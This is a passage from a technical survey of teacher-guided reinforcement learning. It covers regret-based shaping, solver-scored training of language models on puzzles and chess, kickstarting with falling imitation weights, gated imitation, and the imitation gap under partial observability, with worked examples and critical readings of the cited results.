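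The left/right task from the previous section shows the drawback. The step scores subtracted 4 when the student went right, towards a return of 10 instead of the teacher's 6, and then added 8 for the better move. Regret also subtracts 4 for going right, but it adds nothing for the better move. Even if the teacher correctly rates that move at 10, it is then the highest-rated move and has zero regret. The student's total is 10 − 4α on the right and 6 on the left. At α = 1, the setting Xu used, the two paths tie. If the teacher underrates the better move, that move has some regret too, and going left scores higher.

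Xu presents the method as potential-based shaping, with the highest rating in each state as the potential. Such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But the practical formula uses the teacher's rating of the action the student took instead of the potential of the state the student reaches. The two are equivalent only if the ratings are exactly optimal. In that case an action's rating equals its reward plus the discounted potential of the next state, averaged over chance. At α = 1 the student's reward then becomes 2r plus a proper shaping term, so the best policy is the same as for r alone. With less accurate ratings, the terms don't cancel over an episode, and the best policy can change, as the left/right task shows.

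The paper is also inconsistent about the sign: the text subtracts the regret, but the pseudocode adds it. Adding it would give the largest bonus to the action the teacher rates worst. The description of the experiment calls regret a penalty to subtract, so the results presumably come from the version that subtracts it. The source of the ratings is also unclear. Xu trained the teacher with PPO, a standard algorithm that normally learns a value for each state but not for each action, and the paper doesn't explain how Xu got action values from state values.

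Xu ran the test on Lunar Lander, in which a program fires engines to land a craft on a pad. Xu counted the episodes a PPO student needed to reach a reward of 200, over five random seeds.

| Signal added to the game's reward | Episodes to reach 200 |
|---|---|
| None | more than 550 |
| Physics heuristics only | 400 |
| Physics heuristics and regret | 350 |

The paper's headline saving of about 36% is the drop from 550 episodes to 350. Hand-written physics heuristics account for 150 of the 200 episodes saved, and adding regret saved the other 50. There was no run with regret alone. The student's average reward at the end of training was 300, against 140 for plain PPO, but the paper doesn't say whether these averages include the added signals. It is also unknown whether the student overtook its teacher, because the only result given for the teacher is a "75% win-rate".

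### Counting the moves left

*CAST* gets its ratings from a better source, a game solver. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In Rush Hour, the player slides cars until the red one can leave the board. For any position s, the solver can find N(s), the smallest number of moves needed to win, by search in Sokoban and from a precomputed table in Rush Hour. A move from s to s′ scores N(s) − N(s′).

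Take a Sokoban position that the solver can win in 10 moves:

| Student's move | Moves left afterwards | Score | Minus the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 9 | +1 | 0 |
| Into a wall, so nothing changes | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| One step the wrong way | 11 | −1 | −2 |
| Box pushed into a corner for good | no solution | −10 | −11 |

The score is 1 minus the regret. Adding the 1 gives moves that make progress a positive score without changing how the moves rank. A position with no solution would be infinitely far from a win, so the method penalizes the student by only N(s), the number of moves it would otherwise have taken to win.

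Penalties like that −10 are rare but large, so the method first compresses the scores with asinh, which is roughly linear near zero and logarithmic further out. This turns +1 into 0.88 and −10 into −3.0. The method then divides all scores in the batch by their typical size, so that the three games have a similar scale, multiplies them by a weight α of 0.1, and adds them to the signal from winning and losing.

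For the other signal, the language model attempts the same board eight times. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and training compares each attempt with the group's average, giving every turn in an attempt the same credit. If all eight attempts fail, they all equal the average and the signal is zero. The untrained model won only 1.1% of Rush Hour boards, and at that rate more than nine in ten groups would contain no wins. The solver's scores still separate good moves from bad ones in those groups.

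The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table gives the percentage of new boards it solved at the difficulty it trained on. DAPO is the same training method without the solver's scores, and "best rival" is the highest result among four methods that use no solver, including DAPO.

| Game | Untrained | DAPO | Best rival | *CAST* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 44.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
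| Minesweeper | 4.5 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 44.7 |
| Rush Hour | 1.1 | 32.5 | 53.8 | 64.7 |

On harder boards than any in training, the average rose from 18.7% with DAPO to 28.4%. With the solver's scores, training matched DAPO's best result in 50% to 60% of the steps. Some of the improvement transferred to other tasks without further training. The students scored 37.9% in a text-based household simulation, up from 30.2% for the original model, and 22.7% in a simulated web shop, up from 18.8%. The solver took less than 0.01% of the computing time in a training step.

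No student could have beaten the Sokoban or Rush Hour solver, because it solves every test board in the fewest possible moves, N(s). A move can therefore score at most +1, which is what the solver's own moves score.

Minesweeper is different because the solver can't see the mines and sometimes has to guess. The count is the number of cells the solver would still have to open to finish the board. If the student opens a cell that clears a large area, the count can fall by several, and the move then scores more than +1. Much of the extra score is luck, since the student can't see the mines either.

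### How the solver's score becomes imitation

The main theoretical result in *CAST* is that maximising the solver's score amounts to on-policy distillation. A solver has no probabilities to distil, since it only names a best move or counts the moves left. The proof gets around this by treating the solver as soft-optimal, meaning that it picks better moves more often instead of always picking the best:

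π_T(a) ∝ exp(Q_T(s, a)/τ)

Lowering the temperature τ puts more probability on the best move. At τ = 1, the four moves in the Sokoban table get probabilities of 67%, 24%, 9% and about 0.001%. At τ = 0.5, the best move gets 87%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

Q_T(s, a) = τ·log π_T(a) + a term that depends only on the state

The last term and the highest rating in the state are both the same for every move the student could make there, so neither affects which move earns the highest reward. The negative regret therefore differs from τ·log π_T(a) only by a constant in each state. Up to that constant, the solver's score is the log-probability reward, one of the standard forms of the imitation term, and computing it takes only one number per move.

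The proof also assumes that the scores are small enough for asinh to be approximately linear, which is false for dead ends. It further assumes that training treats each turn's score as final and ignores how a move changes the states the student visits later. This is the one-step student from the previous section, and looking one step ahead is enough when the teacher's values are optimal.

Under these assumptions, the student maximises its chance of winning plus β times the average log-probability that the solver gives to its moves, where β is proportional to α and τ. Without a KL correction, the solver term pushes the student towards a single best move, as any log-probability reward would.

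*CAST* argues that the student can nevertheless surpass the solver. The argument relies on the closed-form optimum for a KL penalty, which is the teacher's distribution shifted towards actions with a higher task reward. The paper acknowledges that the objective it trains has no such blended optimum. Even if it did, the shift would matter only where the task reward favours a different move from the solver's. This never happens with a perfect solver, because its move always keeps a win possible. The experiments in Sokoban and Rush Hour therefore can't test the claim.

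Any fixed set of move ratings, good or bad, can be read as the log-probabilities of some teacher, but this implied teacher may play better than the real teacher who supplied the ratings. In the left/right task, the move worth 10 has the highest value on the right-hand side even though the real teacher wouldn't play it, so a student that imitates the implied teacher there will improve on the real one. With a solver, the highest-rated move is the one the teacher plays, so the student can't improve on the teacher this way, and the competition term becomes an imitation term.

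### How much weight the solver's score can bear

Because both signals have roughly unit size before weighting, an α of 0.1 corresponds to a mixing weight λ of about 0.09. *CAST* compared several values of α on Sokoban. With a smaller α, the student learned slowly and levelled off lower, much as it did without a solver. With a larger α, it improved quickly, peaked early and then got worse.

The paper attributes the late decline to the solver's score crowding out the signal from winning. The solver's skill wasn't the limit, since a student that copied it perfectly would win every board. Whatever the cause, the student was failing to follow the solver, so the usual reason for lowering λ, to let the student depart from a mediocre teacher, doesn't apply here.

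The treatment of extreme scores also mattered a great deal. The student learned more slowly without the asinh step and stayed below the full method throughout, because a few dead ends dominated the updates. Without the rescaling, it kept pace with the full method early on but later levelled off and then got worse.

For Rush Hour, the experimenters also replaced the exact solver with a frozen network trained to estimate values from wins and losses, without using the true distances. The student trained with this network ended only slightly below the one trained with the solver, and still above the students trained with neither. A trained network could therefore serve as the teacher in tasks that have no solver, though good values are fairly easy to learn on Rush Hour's small board.

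### Matching a program at every step

The programs that Zhou and colleagues wrote to play nine browser games completed 93.0% of episodes while collecting training data. Their completion rates ranged from 74.4% in Chrome Dino, a game about jumping over cacti, to 100% in five of the games. When a program makes a mistake, the match bonus gives the student no credit for avoiding it.

The student first underwent supervised training on the programs' recorded play. It then trained on states from its own play, using direct imitation and the match bonus together. Direct imitation raised the probability of the program's action, while the match bonus rewarded the student's own sampled actions when they matched the program's. Both are imitation terms, so λ is 1 in this notation, and the reward doesn't include the outcome of the game. The team then removed one part at a time.

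| Training after the supervised phase | Episodes completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 67.8% |
| Direct imitation only | 28.1% | 57.0% |
| Match bonus only | 39.4% | 64.7% |
| Both, all steps weighted equally | 40.6% | 68.0% |
| Both, critical steps weighted more | 57.8% | 81.3% |

Every reduced version completed fewer episodes than the student had before this phase began. Each percentage comes from 360 episodes, though, so differences of three or four points could easily be chance. The full combination clearly helped, and direct imitation alone clearly did harm, taking the student from 65.0% to zero in Chrome Dino.

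Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training complement each other. Part of the difficulty is that these games consist mostly of waiting, and the program does nothing new in 93.2% of the recorded steps. A student can therefore agree with its teacher nearly all the time and still miss every jump. The match bonus partly avoids this problem because it compares several actions sampled from the same state, and if they all match, the student learns nothing from the comparison. That may be why the bonus did less damage on its own. Giving critical steps extra weight addresses the problem more directly.

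The finished student was well behind its teachers overall, at 57.8% against 93.0%, and in Temple Run 2 it scored 17.5% against 100%. Chrome Dino is the exception, with 90.0% for the student and 74.4% for the program. Those two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the student played eight episodes of each task, while the program played each task until it had 25 successes or had used up 50 attempts, so harder tasks count for more in the program's average. The student's figure also comes from only 40 episodes. If the student did overtake the program, its reward had not encouraged it to do so.

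### Chess: a strong grader and weak students

Hwang and colleagues used a chess network as the teacher. It was trained on 15 billion moves evaluated by Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, and solves 95.4% of the puzzles in their test set. The students were three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1. Each student received a position and a list of legal moves, reasoned in writing and named a move. The reward was the network's estimate of that move's chance of winning, so a 67% chance gave a reward of 0.67.

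In training, this has the same effect as scoring by regret. The student answers the same position eight times, and the average of the eight rewards is subtracted from each one. A move's win probability is the best available win probability minus the move's regret. The best available win probability is the same for all eight answers, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the move the network rates highest again earns the most.

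The graded reward generally worked better than a reward of 1 for the puzzle's official solution and 0 for anything else. With the all-or-nothing reward, the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model learned nothing useful. The graded reward also worked better than supervised training on the correct moves. But every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, whereas a chess program rated 1800, the level of a good club player, solves 66.5%.

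Hwang and colleagues also rewarded moves by their rank among the legal moves instead of their win probability, but the models ended up at a similar level. (As printed, their rank formula gives the best move 0 and the worst 1, which must be a mistake.) They also had OpenAI's o3 model write out its reasoning on 1,000 positions, and trained two of the students on this reasoning before reinforcement learning. The students' reasoning became more thorough, but this didn't help them solve more puzzles after reinforcement learning, and the Llama model did worse.

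They think this happened because the students knew too little chess to begin with. They tested six models, the three students and their instruction-tuned versions, by giving each a position and up to five moves and asking for the resulting position. None of the models ever got it right. When asked to choose the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, barely above chance. When the prompt left out the list of legal moves, reinforcement learning made no progress. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, and scoring each move can't supply the ones it lacks.

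The knowledge gap is real, but it may not explain all of the missing performance. A grader can only grade the moves a student proposes, and a student that proposes the same poor move eight times learns nothing from it. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed only how the student's moves were collected. If the best move wasn't among the student's answers, the moves already tried were removed from its list of options and it was asked again. The students were two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and Stockfish supplied the rewards. Both solved more puzzles than with ordinary training, and the 3-billion-parameter model overtook a 7-billion-parameter one trained the ordinary way. At least some of the missing performance was therefore due to students trying too few different moves.

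Zhang and colleagues also found that the students learned somewhat better when the reward was the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw than when it was the win probability alone or the move's rank. Training on a fixed set of puzzle positions produced better puzzle solvers, while training on positions from games against an engine produced better play in full games.

A more direct way to test the knowledge explanation is to teach the model chess before reinforcement learning. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) took the best line of play from Stockfish and had Gemini 3 Flash write an explanation that reached it as if by independent analysis. After training on about 39,000 of these explanations, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from finding the right first move in almost no puzzles to finding it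 in 40.9%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for Stockfish's move and 0 otherwise, raised this to 48.1%. The result supports Hwang and colleagues' view that chess knowledge was missing, but it also shows that training after pretraining can supply it. The two studies' scores aren't comparable, since the earlier one required the whole solution and this one only the first move.

Tang and colleagues found no benefit from a finer reward. When they gave half credit for a move with the correct starting or finishing square, accuracy fell to 39.3%, below its level before reinforcement learning. With a credit of 0.2, it reached only 41.6%. But a move can share a square with the best move and still lose the game. Because this partial credit measured only resemblance to the best move, the result isn't evidence against grading by win probability.

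The paper also says that its student surpassed its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% of the puzzles when it had to find the moves itself. The reward counted Stockfish's moves as correct, so a student can at best match Stockfish on that measure.

Language models have since improved at chess but have not caught up with specialised networks. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a model called QUEEN played 32 games against eight engines and earned the highest rating of the language models compared, more than 450 points above a Gemini model. It rated below the chess network Leela, and the paper attributes this gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

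## A teacher whose influence is reduced as the student improves

A fixed mixing weight has to suit both the start of training, when almost any guidance from the teacher helps, and the end, when the student may outperform the teacher. In the Sokoban runs of *CAST*, a larger weight on the solver's score led to faster progress early in training but a decline later. One remedy is to start with a large weight and reduce it, either on a schedule or in response to the student's results.

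### Kickstarting

The main example is kickstarting, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed at DeepMind for researchers who already have a trained agent and want to train a new one with a different design. The old agent stays frozen and serves as the teacher. The student plays, and at every step the teacher gives its own probabilities for the actions available in the student's situation. Training minimises

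ℓ_RL + λ_k·H(π_T, π_S)

Here ℓ_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which trains the student to earn more task reward. H is the cross-entropy, −Σ π_T(a)·log π_S(a), which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight λ_k can change at each training update k.

The method has a fixed teacher, intermediate evaluations and an imitation term. Its competition term is just the task reward, which doesn't compare the student with the teacher. The task reward always has a weight of 1, so λ_k acts like β in the KL formula rather than as a share of the total. A λ_k of 1 therefore corresponds to a mixing weight of 0.5, and a λ_k of 2 to 0.67. Cross-entropy differs from KL(π_T‖π_S) only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so it also lets the student take actions that the teacher never takes.

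Schmitt and colleagues mostly left the choice of λ_k to population-based training, in which many copies of the student train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, each copy's score is compared with that of another copy picked at random. If the other copy's score is clearly better, its network and settings replace those of the first. Small random changes to the settings introduce new values. A large λ_k remains in use only as long as the students that use it score well, so the weight can fall without a preset schedule.

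The test was DMLab-30, in which a single agent has to learn 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, such as navigating mazes, collecting food and playing laser tag. Each task's score is capped at 100, which represents human performance, and the final score is the average across tasks. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of play, and the student was a much larger network.

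| Score reached | Frames needed with the teacher | Frames needed without | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 billion | 0.99 billion | 6.9 times |
| 40 | 1.39 billion | 3.26 billion | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 5.31 billion | 8.14 billion | 1.5 times |

The student matched its teacher after about a billion frames, and by two billion its λ_k was almost negligible. At 10 billion frames it scored 56.9, which is 43% more than the teacher. Most of that lead came from the larger network, because the same network reached 51.9 without a teacher. The teacher added five points to the final score, but its main benefit was faster learning. The frame counts exclude the teacher's own training, which is reasonable if the teacher already exists.

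The gains were much larger with a separate specialist teacher for each task. The student scored 73.8, and it reached 50 in 0.85 billion frames, 9.6 times faster than without teachers. One specialist had learned nothing because points were so rare in its task, laser tag against a single opponent. Its weight quickly went to zero, and the student mastered the task with skills learned from the specialist for the three-opponent version. Overall, separate weights for each teacher were hardly better than one shared weight that changed over time. A constant shared weight did poorly, and a student trained only to copy the specialists fell further and further behind.

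DeepMind later used a similar loss to train its Adaptive Agent, with a 23-million-parameter teacher. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the imitation term applied only during the first four billion updates.

### Fixed and falling weights

Schmitt and colleagues also tried weights that they set by hand, with the same small teacher and large student.

| Weight λ_k | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
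|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Population-based training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

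At one billion frames, all the taught students were within about two points of each other, so the early results didn't show which schedule would turn out best. By 10 billion, the students with a constant weight showed the teacher ceiling clearly: they were a point or two above their teacher and more than ten points below the untaught student. Every falling weight did better than a constant one, but withdrawing the teacher slowly removed most or all of the benefit. Two of the falling schedules ended slightly below the untaught student, even though their students had trained without the teacher for the last six billion frames or more.

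The differences among the falling schedules may be partly chance. Raising the starting weight from 1 to 2 lowered the score by nine points when the weight fell over two billion frames, but raised it by one point when the weight fell over one billion. Each score is the average of the three best members of a population, with no measure of how much it would vary between repeated experiments. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap of almost 20 points between the constant weights and the best falling ones.

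Reducing the imitation weight doesn't guarantee that the student overtakes its teacher. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used a frozen teacher that had trained for 400 million frames on Atari games. The student trained for only 10 million frames, with the teacher's influence ending after six million. Kickstarting was one of the stronger methods they tested, but the student's performance fell as the teacher's influence declined, and it never passed the teacher. This student chose actions by predicting their future rewards, so the imitation loss changed its predictions as well as its behaviour. A method that first trained the student on recordings of the teacher's play, then gradually reduced the teacher's influence, beat the teacher in 75% of runs.

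### A teacher that could only stand

The ceiling on the student's performance can be much lower when the teacher has learned a different task. *Policy composition in reinforcement learning via multi-objective policy optimization* (Mishra, Anand and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated humanoid that falls to the ground at the start of each episode and must get up, then walk forward at a set speed. The frozen teacher had only learned to get up and stand.

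The imitation term was the KL divergence from this teacher, and its strength ε_teacher stayed constant during training. The task reward's strength was 0.1 in every run. In this algorithm, each strength limits how far one objective can move the policy in an update, so the balance between the objectives, unlike λ, doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

When the student's task was also to stand, a tighter constraint made it learn faster. On the walking task, all the taught students learned faster at first, since getting up is part of the task. Some untaught students later overtook them, and whether and when this happened depended on ε_teacher. The untaught students could overtake because the teacher has no noticeable forward speed. A walking student has to act differently from the teacher at almost every step, and the constraint stays just as tight after the student has stood up. These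 results come from learning curves averaged over ten runs per setting.

Mishra and colleagues added a second teacher, which could walk but had never learned to get up. The student set how closely it followed each teacher based on what it observed. This student did better than one without teachers, and about as well as one with a hand-written rule that switched teachers based on head height. Because the weights vary with the situation, a teacher can keep its influence where it is useful. But the second teacher already knew how to walk, so the improvement can't be attributed to the flexible weights alone.

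### Sudden and gradual withdrawal

The weight can also drop from 1 to 0 in a single step. *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2018) presents LOKI, an algorithm that trains the student only to imitate for K updates and only on the task reward after that. K is chosen at random between a lower and an upper limit. In the experiments, the probability of switching after n updates was proportional to n³. With limits of 10 and 20, a switch after 20 updates is eight times as likely as one after 10.

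K is random to make a proof possible. This kind of imitation is guaranteed to perform well only on average over many updates, and any single update can leave the student worse than before. With a random K, the student's expected performance at the switch is such an average, and the n³ rule gives later updates more weight. Cheng and colleagues prove that the student at the switch is on average as good as its teacher, apart from an error term that is small if the student's network can represent the teacher's behaviour well. Continuing from there is almost as good as starting reinforcement learning from the teacher's own policy.

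The experiments used a pendulum, a one-legged hopper, two walking robots and a robot arm, with 25 runs per task and partly trained policies as teachers. Imitation alone was quick: on one of the walkers, the student took about 15 updates to match a teacher that had trained for 100, but then it stopped improving. LOKI improved just as fast at first, kept improving, and finally matched a student that had started as an exact copy of the teacher. None of the other methods switched at a fixed time, so the experiments don't show whether choosing the switching time at random matters in practice.

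One rival method gave a constant weight of 0.5 to step scores based on the teacher's values, and the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. On the hopper and both walkers it did worse than learning without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues blame the value estimates, which came from the teacher's own play and were unreliable in other states, so the result is weaker evidence against constant weights than it looks. On the pendulum and the arm, where the estimates were more reliable, the constant mixture beat the teacher. LOKI doesn't need the teacher's values because it copies the teacher's actions.

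*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) compared sudden and gradual withdrawal of the teacher's influence in a simulation where a program defends a computer network. The frozen teacher had trained for only 100 episodes, so that students, which trained for 500, could overtake it.

| Form of guidance | How it ended | Result |
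|---|---|---|
| Reward bonus for following the teacher's advice | Stopped at episode 40, or cut by 10% per training interval | No better than without a teacher |
| Imitation loss | Stopped after three intervals, or cut by 25% per interval | Teacher's level by about episode 20 instead of 110 |
| Blocking all other actions | Stopped after four intervals, or eased by 25% per interval | High scores at first, then a drop |

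The form of guidance mattered much more than the way it ended. With the imitation loss, students reached the teacher's level equally fast whether the guidance stopped suddenly or faded. The bonus, which was 2.5 for the recommended action and 1 for any other action on the recommended machine, probably failed because the student learns from it only when it happens to try the right action, while the loss steers the student towards that action every time. Blocking produced good scores immediately because the teacher was in effect making the decisions. As Tholl and colleagues eased the block, the score fell from about 50 to 40.

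The untaught student had caught up with the others by about episode 180. With the imitation loss, students reached the teacher's level about 90 episodes sooner, which is less than the 100 episodes used to train the teacher.

A bonus can also reward a whole answer instead of single steps. *Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bonus in one version of ICPO, a method for training language models on mathematics problems. The "expert" in ICPO is the student itself with a worked example of another problem in its prompt, rather than a frozen teacher. Every correct answer earns 1, and a correct answer written with the help of an example earns a bonus of 1 − t/400 at training step t. The total reward for such an answer therefore falls linearly from 2 at the start of training to 1 at the end.

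| Model and tests | Without the bonus | With the fading bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, other subjects | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, other subjects | 74.3 | 75.3 |

The bonus slightly lowered the results in mathematics and raised them in other subjects. Huang and colleagues see this as a more balanced trade-off, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all of each model's gain in other subjects came from one of three tests, a different one for each model. They didn't report a run with a constant bonus, so we can't tell whether the fading helped. *SG-OPD* (2026) uses a similar schedule with a real teacher. It trains the student on a few of the teacher's correct answers and reduces their weight along a cosine curve.

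### Letting the results decide

All these timetables require a guess about how fast the student will learn. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that students stopped getting closer to their teacher anywhere from training step 50 to step 90, depending on the model and the task. Its method for language-model agents drops the frozen teacher once the gap has stopped shrinking and the student has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate. On simulated household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter student trained this way succeeded 11 percentage points more often than one trained with a constant weight. GATS, also for language-model agents, withdraws its teacher as well. TGRL adjusts its weight by comparing the student with one that learns from the task reward alone.

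Reward-Aware Trajectory Shaping uses a smooth gate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aware Trajectory Shaping for Few-step Visual Generation*, applied it to image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The student has to manage with three to eight steps, while the teacher gets 50. The teacher isn't frozen, because its weights are a moving average of the student's. A separate model scores the finished images, and the imitation term is multiplied by

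g = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_T − R_S)/τ))

where R_T and R_S are the teacher's and student's scores, and τ sets how sharply the gate reacts. If the student trails by 3τ, g is 0.95, and if it leads by 3τ, g is 0.05. When the two are level, g is 0.5, so imitation still has half its full strength at that point.

The table shows scores from the same model that supplied the training reward.

| Training | Score with 3 steps | Score with 8 steps |
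|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Imitation only | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| Both, without the gate | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| Both, with the gate | 32.2 | 33.8 |

The gated version also came first on two other measures of image quality that weren't used in training. During training, the student's rewards rose above the teacher's. The gate made a large difference with three steps and a small one with eight. But a gate also lowers the average weight on imitation. Li and colleagues didn't test a lower constant weight without the gate, so some of the improvement might have come from less imitation overall.

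Gates can also be all-or-nothing. For off-road driving, *TADPO* (2026) trains the student on the teacher's actions only when the teacher's return is higher than the student's estimated return.

In *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019) switched off the imitation reward more often as the student's success rate rose. The student had to reach a goal on a grid with traps, using recordings of an expert that might move differently, for example like a chess knight when the student moved like a king. The imitation reward came from a discriminator, so this setup has no fixed teacher either. In each episode, the chance of switching that reward off equalled the student's recent success rate, so at 80% success, about four episodes in five used only the task reward.

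The gate generally helped, though often by only a few percentage points when the student and the expert moved in the same way. When the student had all of the expert's moves and some extra ones, it reached the goal in about 15% fewer steps with the gate. But the gate can't help a student that is failing. One type of discriminator took consecutive positions as input, so it could easily identify a student whose moves the expert never made. In those cases, the student's success rate stayed below 5%, so the imitation reward that was hindering it almost never switched off.

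Few of these experiments varied the weight and nothing else.

| Experiment | Weights compared | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | Constant, falling and self-tuned | Learning rate and exploration bonus, tuned in each run |
| Mishra and colleagues, one teacher | Several constant values | Nothing |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sudden switch and constant mixture | Type of teacher signal and size of updates |
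| Tholl and colleagues, imitation loss | None, suddenly stopped and fading | Exploration bonus |
| Huang and colleagues | None and fading | Nothing |
| Żołna and colleagues | Constant and gated | An extra input that marks episodes without imitation |

The case against a constant weight is therefore fairly strong, at least when the student can surpass the teacher. There is much less evidence that a gate works better than a good schedule. In the DMLab-30 experiments, the self-tuned weight scored 56.9, while the hand-set falling weights scored between 50.3 and 60.8. The advantage of the self-tuned weight was that it avoided having to try six schedules to find a good one.

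### A reward for lingering near the goal

An imitation reward can also fail because of its sign. In the grid tasks, the usual reward would have been −log μ, where μ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the student's rather than the expert's. Since μ is between 0 and 1, this reward is always positive. Every extra step adds reward, so the student can earn more by delaying reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

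Suppose the discriminator can't distinguish the student from the teacher, so μ is 0.5 and each step earns 0.69. Reaching the goal earns 1, and as in the experiments, each reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. A student next to the goal with 20 moves left gets 1.69 for stepping onto it, but about 6.1 for walking around it until time runs out. With the task reward's weight at 1, the imitation weight would have to fall below about 0.19 before finishing gave the higher total. A schedule that starts with a large imitation weight would therefore first teach the student to stay near the goal without reaching it.

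Żołna and colleagues report that training with this reward was very unstable and usually failed. To solve this, they subtracted −log 0.5, or 0.69, from the reward at every step. A step now gets zero reward if the discriminator rates the expert and the student equally likely to have taken it, a positive reward if it rates the expert more likely, and a negative reward if it rates the student more likely. The student therefore loses reward by circling the goal once the discriminator has learned that the expert doesn't do it. Another version subtracts the average imitation reward of each training batch, so the imitation rewards in a batch add up to zero.

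Subtracting too large a correction creates the opposite incentive. If every step carried a penalty of 0.3, a student with 20 moves left and no chance of reaching the goal would lose about 2.6 by playing on. It would lose only 1.3 by stepping straight onto a trap, which carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode.

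## A teacher that sees more than the student

Reducing the teacher's weight over time works when the student can first follow its teacher and later overtake it. Some students can't follow their teacher because it acts on information they don't have. This is common in robotics. In a simulator, the teacher can read the exact position of every object, but the student has to work from camera images or touch sensors, as it will on a real robot. A student that only imitates such a teacher can end up performing far worse than the teacher.

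The methods ADVISOR (2020) and TGRL (2023) address the case where the teacher sees more than the student. In both, a frozen teacher gives its action probabilities at every step, and the imitation term is based on those probabilities. The competition term is just the task reward, as in kickstarting. HEPO (2025) has no teacher and replaces the hand-set weight with a constraint. RAIL (2026) has a teacher but trains it along with the student.

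### The imitation gap

A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The student earns a reward of 1 for opening the right door and 0 for opening the wrong one. It can also find out where the prize is, which lowers its reward by 0.1. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) adapts this example from a classic puzzle about a tiger.

The teacher knows where the prize is, so it opens the right door at once and earns 1. The student's best strategy is to look first, for a total of 0.9, but the teacher never looks and so never demonstrates this. It goes left in half the episodes and right in the other half, and to the student these episodes look identical at the start. If the student goes left with probability p and right with probability q, its average imitation loss is

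−½·log p − ½·log q

which is lowest at p = q = 0.5. Any probability the student gives to looking has to come out of p or q, and raises the loss. The trained student therefore picks a door at random and earns 0.5.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that in any situation, a student that imitates perfectly has action probabilities equal to the average of the teacher's over all the states the student can't tell apart. They call the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

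The gap can reduce the student's reward even when the student has no way to find the missing information. In another version by Li and colleagues, the student can't find out where the prize is, but the prize is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. An imitator still picks a door at random and averages 0.75, while always going left would average 1. The teacher's actions show where the prize is in each episode, but not how much it is worth.

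A small enough imitation weight β solves the first version. Suppose the task reward counts in full and the student loses 4β for any action the teacher would never take. Guessing is wrong half the time, so it's worth 0.5 − 2β. Looking first is worth 0.9 − 4β, because the teacher never looks but agrees with the student's choice of door afterwards. Looking is therefore better when β is below 0.2, which corresponds to a mixing weight λ of about 0.17. However, a weight this low also makes little use of the teacher's advice after the student has looked, when that advice is excellent.

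### A separate weight for each state

ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, therefore sets the weight state by state. Its loss in state s is

w(s)·H(π_T, π) + (1 − w(s))·ℓ_RL(s)

where H is the same cross-entropy as in kickstarting and ℓ_RL is the reinforcement learning loss. The weight w(s) is the mixing weight λ for that state alone.

To find out where the student can follow the teacher, ADVISOR trains an imitator. This is an extra output layer on the student's network, which learns only by imitation and doesn't control the student's actions. The weight depends on how well the imitator reproduces the teacher's probabilities:

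w(s) = exp(−α·KL(π_T‖π_imitator))

In the two-door example, the imitator gives each door a probability of 0.5 before looking, while the teacher is certain. The divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and with α = 5 the weight is 0.03. After looking, the imitator can match the teacher, so the divergence is close to zero and the weight is close to 1. Early in training, the imitator matches the teacher poorly everywhere, so the weight is low even where the student could follow the teacher. Some versions of ADVISOR start with a period of pure imitation.

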